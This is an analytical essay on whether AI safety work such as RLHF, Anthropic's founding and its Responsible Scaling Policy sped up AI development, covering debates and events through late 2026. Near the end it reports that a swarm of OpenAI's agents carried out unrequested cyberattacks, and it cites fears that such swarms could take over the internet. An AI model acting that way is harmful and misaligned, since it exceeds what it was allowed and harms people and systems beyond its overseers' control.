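Christiano published his defence of RLHF two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that researchers had to try the simple method before they could study its failures or build anything better, and that it had so far made little difference to AI companies' income. Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that he was baffled. He thought RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3, which few members of the public had used, and ChatGPT, which was setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft.

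Christiano answered that ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues. He said ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for many more people to use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3.

Ngo counters with OpenAI's announcement that its contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He adds that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, citing the opening chart of the InstructGPT paper. If that were true, RLHF would have improved a model with supervised training more than making it over a hundred times larger, and Christiano's position would be untenable.

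Ngo has misread the chart. Ouyang and colleagues scored each model by how often contractors preferred its answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which served only as the baseline. The model that the small InstructGPT beat was GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Since InstructGPT had gone through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, that result can't show which of the two was responsible for the improvement.

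In the relevant comparison, between models of equal size, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So RLHF improved on supervised training, but by nothing like a hundredfold. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, suggested to Ngo that the published results were inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had tested for this with new contractors, who preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, although both groups came from the same hiring firms.

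The other evidence is weaker. Hassabis said of Sparrow that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", but he was comparing it with a raw network, so his argument has the same problem as Ngo's. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka and Ngo cite it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. It would be strong evidence against Christiano's view if Microsoft had done the supervised training well, but a commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF, including Google's LaMDA, did not. Habryka also based his claim about how Microsoft trained Sydney on another user's guess.

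Christiano therefore seems to have underrated how much RLHF improved answers, and perhaps even more how much it prevented embarrassing ones. He may still be right about the launch, because a free chatbot that was somewhat worse and ruder could have caused much the same sensation, and Google already had a dialogue model in early 2022.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than their argument suggests. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Once he explained that he was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano said he could probably agree. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks. In a footnote added long after he published the post, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF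 and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The two men's estimates for ChatGPT date from early 2023, before most of the spending took place, and now look low. One man was defending his own research and the other was among its fiercest critics, and neither had a model that others could test. Ngo complains that Christiano's original post did not mention ChatGPT, a strange omission from an account of RLHF's commercial effects published in January 2023.

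### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that RLHF was defensible even if it did speed up AI progress. Without it, he said, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up once they noticed. Progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later, when the models were more dangerous. Altman made a similar case for faster research at OpenAI.

Whether such a catch-up happens depends mainly on what limits spending. Suppose spending on the largest models starts at $10 million and rises tenfold each year. The rise begins in year 0 or, if researchers held back, in year 2.

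| Year | Early start, spending capped at $10 billion | Early start, no cap | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | – |
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | – |
| 2 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 3 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 4 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

If the supply of chips caps spending at $10 billion, the late starters have caught up by year 5. Holding back gained no lasting delay, and it cost the world two years of experience with large models. Even then the early starters have spent about $31 billion in total against $11 billion, so they may well be ahead in knowledge. If investment raises the cap by paying for new chip factories, the late starters stay two years behind. They reach $100 billion in year 6, when the early starters had it in year 4. (Nobody can multiply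 spending by ten for long, but the delay lasts for as long as the cap keeps moving.)

Events since 2023 support the assumption that investment raises the cap. Ngo notes that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Altman later sought enormous sums for new chip factories, which shocked Ngo because it contradicted what Altman had told him about the danger of a surplus of computing power. One commenter objected that chip factories are already working at full capacity, so extra money can't produce many more chips soon. That does limit supply for a year or two, but the overhang argument works only if the limit lasts until the late starters reach it.

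Another commenter defended a more careful version of the argument, in which the important thing is how fast AI improves once it is close to being dangerous, whatever the date. On this view, if AI systems begin to improve their own software, they will do it more slowly when there are fewer chips, and an earlier start means fewer chips. The example above doesn't refute this version, because the commenter accepts that danger would arrive sooner. But the argument works only if the critical period comes before the boom in chip-building. A third commenter thought the two would probably coincide, which would make it about the worst time to try to use up the overhang.

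Ngo objects more broadly that safety researchers used overhangs to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they already worked on. Some defended faster research, and others defended more investment or wider public awareness. Each assumed that another bottleneck would slow progress later, but no bottleneck will remain if they succeed in speeding up everything.

### Sam Marks's reply

Sam Marks gave the most substantial answer to Ngo. Marks leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and acknowledges having an interest in the outcome. Reading Ngo's account of Christiano's choices, Marks thought "that's definitely what I would do" at each step. Marks agrees that a change of career would be warranted if those choices made the world worse.

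But Marks doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, such as ignoring instructions or making things up. Any method that fixes them will make the products more valuable and attract more investment. A method that solved the deeper problems would probably do the same. One would therefore expect to find evidence that alignment research helped companies sell AI whether the research was good or bad for the world.

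Ngo would also have to count the benefits, which Marks accuses him of treating as close to nothing. Today's AI systems could cause a great deal of havoc and mostly don't. They roughly write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for investigating other AI systems. Marks thinks all three benefits probably come in large part from the decision to build AI out of language models, so Christiano and Irving may have been right that this was a safer route. Marks also defends starting with RLHF, because if researchers had gone straight to a more elaborate method and it had worked, they could not have told whether human ratings alone would have been enough.

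On overhangs Marks gives way, calling the arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and crediting Ngo's point about AI that improves its own software.

Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck. He declines to weigh the harms against the benefits because he doesn't think anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. His main concern is how much the people involved were finding safety reasons for work they wanted to do anyway because it was exciting, prestigious or well paid. He compares the situation to the years before the First World War, with a banner reading "SAFETY" over the desks of people in crucial parts of the arms industry. Marks suggested a closer comparison with engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing this also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and said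 it was roughly how he saw Marks's work.

As a remedy, Ngo wants the community to treat any defence that depends on hard-to-judge counterfactuals as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has already shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. One commenter replied that this rule would exclude a lot of good work along with the bad, and that people who want to improve the world can't avoid guessing at consequences. The rule also makes Ngo's case difficult to answer, because a researcher who defends RLHF by carefully estimating its effects is making the kind of argument Ngo distrusts.

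Marks's more practical test is whether a researcher would be glad for every AI company to read the results. A researcher who would be glad is probably not just trying to help one company win. Marks passes this test less clearly than before, having recently published less. One reason for publishing less is that some of the work reveals how Anthropic trains its models or makes them more commercially valuable.

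Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, no defender of OpenAI, had warmly praised one of its early papers on human feedback. Yudkowsky explained that he had mainly liked the researchers' decision to measure how the method breaks down when pushed too far. Even so, Ngo wrote that this might shift him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

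## Anthropic as a safety-minded competitor

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, months after GPT-3 came out, and several of the people who had built it left with him. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and a few of these colleagues founded Anthropic. They meant it to compete with OpenAI and to be more careful than OpenAI was.

Anthropic's founders had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders, but accounts differ on why. Critics say Amodei felt that Altman had misled him when OpenAI quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product with Microsoft. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he hadn't left because of the Microsoft deal or commerce as such. He said it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's. Anthropic was selling its own models by 2023, which fits his claim that commerce wasn't the reason. His explanation also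 makes concern for safety hard to separate from an ordinary wish to be in charge.

### The first $700 million

Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. The round raised $124 million, some of it from Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His exchange FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares, or roughly 70% of the total raised in the two rounds.

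Tallinn has said that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI founders can raise money easily. He believes the founders chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit from shaping their early plans. He is defending his own investment, but he is probably right about the first round, since the founders had just built the most impressive language model in the world. FTX would have been harder to replace, because in the spring of 2022 technology shares were falling, Anthropic had no product, and few investors would have paid half a billion dollars for non-voting shares.

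Tallinn concedes that having investors known to worry about AI may have helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest largely because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans. Tallinn had the same worry and talked it over with Yudkowsky, but still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

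Anthropic's leaders keep their distance from the EA label, but the company has clear ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. She is married to Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic. Dario Amodei was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge, an EA promise to give away a tenth of one's income, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Shultz (2026), a hostile critic, writes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company's newly rich staff include open effective altruists and others "hiding in plain sight", though he gives no numbers.

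### The case for joining the race

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the fullest early statement of the company's reasoning, begins with a forecast. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and larger models had kept getting better in predictable ways. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition to powerful AI lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected. The forecast was reasonable, but it partly described the founders' own work, since the same document credits them with working out the scaling laws and leading the training of GPT-3. Ngo makes this complaint about Amodei, saying that he helped create the race he then said he had to join.

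Next comes the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic gave four reasons:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how both dangers and remedies change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it.

These are good reasons to want access to such models, but they don't show that a safety group has to build and sell them. In 2021 a safety group had little alternative, because rivals were unlikely to open their unreleased models to outsiders. By late 2026 Anthropic was working with "embedded evaluators", independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access, which suggests that companies could have arranged more access earlier if they had wanted to.

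The last part of the case is that Anthropic can make other companies safer, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods for others to use and adopts responsible practices that attract good staff, which pushes rivals to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon become much more interested in that practice. A respected company can also argue for better laws. If all this works, the risk from AI, including from other companies' models, is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

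Amodei admits to a tension in the plan. A leading company can pull others upward harder, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### The case against

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak objects that the statement leaves out incentives. He argues that founders, investors and employees would all have enormous reasons to speed up, and that a company that says it won't give in to these incentives owes its readers an explanation. He also objects that Anthropic didn't explain why other laboratories would take notice of its safety research.

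A 2025 LessWrong post goes further and calls Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Its author argues that they sped up AI twice, by scaling GPT at OpenAI and by founding a rival that competed on capabilities, and that nothing they did later could make up for either. He also describes a pattern across companies in which founders' talk of safety attracts worried engineers and sympathetic early investors, and the company then comes to depend on much larger sums from people who want a return. He grants that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI but still considers it reckless.

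The description of the money has held up well. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion from the share sale and $26 billion more in a private placement. The claim that nothing could outweigh the acceleration depends on the author's belief that AGI can't be controlled, so someone who thinks alignment research can succeed has no reason to accept the claim.

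One Anthropic employee replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong and that he would have resigned years earlier if he had agreed with it. Another commenter argued more generally that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is that people who worry less do the work, and the slowdown is a smaller effect. This argument is persuasive for a single engineer choosing a job, but less so for founding a company, which can change how every other company behaves.

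A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60% if someone else in the race does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, competing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if the extra competition makes its rivals hurry, and the chance of a good outcome when one of them wins falls to 50%, the overall chance is back at 60%. If Anthropic's example instead makes them more careful, and that chance rises to 65%, the overall chance is 70%. All these numbers are invented, but with anything like them, Anthropic's effect on its rivals matters about as much as its own carefulness.

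### Holding back Claude

The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint is its delay in releasing Claude, its chatbot. The company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, so Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by waiting.

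But Anthropic's existence hurried OpenAI despite this restraint. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks, which became ChatGPT. This is the most direct evidence that Anthropic made a rival release something sooner, and it comes from a time when Anthropic was as careful as it has ever been. OpenAI had the model and was already planning a chatbot, so the rumour probably brought the launch forward by months at most. The effect on when powerful AI arrives was smaller still if Christiano and Habryka were even roughly right that cancelling ChatGPT altogether would have delayed powerful AI by only weeks.

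### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Many early supporters believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier. Moskovitz reportedly thought this was an explicit policy. When a LessWrong user asked several Anthropic employees about this, some said it had never been a commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time.

Anthropic's published wording is narrower than what Moskovitz believed. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Neither sentence rules out building the world's best model, though a reader could easily think they do, especially alongside the story of Claude.

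A month later, TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it advertised Claude 3 as better than GPT-4. Anthropic's defenders replied on the EA Forum that a small lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4's release, would hardly speed up the race. Their argument was fair at the time, but by 2026 Amodei was writing of his company's "commercial lead".

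By April 2023 at the latest, Anthropic had plans to lead, and it never announced a change of policy. It doesn't seem to have broken a written promise. But Moskovitz was an early investor, so if he misunderstood the policy, either the founders told him more in private than they published or they did little to correct him.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic put its promises in writing in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of safety levels, loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models capable of more serious harm would need stronger security and safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

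Rivals copied the idea. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason, because the British government had asked leading companies to set out such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But Anthropic had been lobbying for these policies, so the government's request partly reflected the influence Anthropic had hoped to have.

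Critics thought voluntary policies would give governments an excuse to put off binding rules. Christiano, who had recently become a trustee of Anthropic, supported the policies but wrote that they were no substitute for regulation. Anthropic's record on regulation was mixed. In 2024 it objected to a California bill, SB 1047, partly because the bill would have let the state punish companies for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

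The companies later loosened their promises too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its own policy, which dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the stricter measures in the second group. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while others went ahead.

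That position is coherent and may be correct. But it was already clear in 2023 that competitors might go ahead, and the original promise was valuable because Anthropic made it despite that risk. Before joining, and again as new policies appeared, one employee wrote down what would make him resign, including a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy. Another LessWrong user asked him why the third version didn't count as one, and what good the policy was if Anthropic would predictably change it once it became too burdensome.

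### The call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

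In the same essay he said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a problem for Anthropic's original case, which rested on the need to do safety research on the frontier models of the day. If researchers could learn so little from those models, being at the frontier in 2023 was useful mainly for staying there until the models became worth studying.

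The other leaders answered within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Hassabis called the direction correct. This looks like the influence Anthropic's founders had wanted, but Congress was also threatening to act, which gave every company a reason to look responsible. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that there were no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

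On 30 November Amodei proposed that such laws might require testing and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape for their own benefit. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that make small custom models could not.

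This is a serious objection to licensed testing if the rules cover small models. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks had responded to the September essay by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their call was just a bid for regulatory capture.

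Anthropic then slowed down a little. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after dozens of earlier transfers. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

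Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because a delay that loses a company its place in the race may do little to postpone those capabilities. The company's researchers keep working during the six weeks, and other companies don't have to wait.

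Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which sounds like a smaller measure but might do more. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

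Lifland thinks all of this falls far short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei still rejects a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

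Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some accuse it of pushing the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety.
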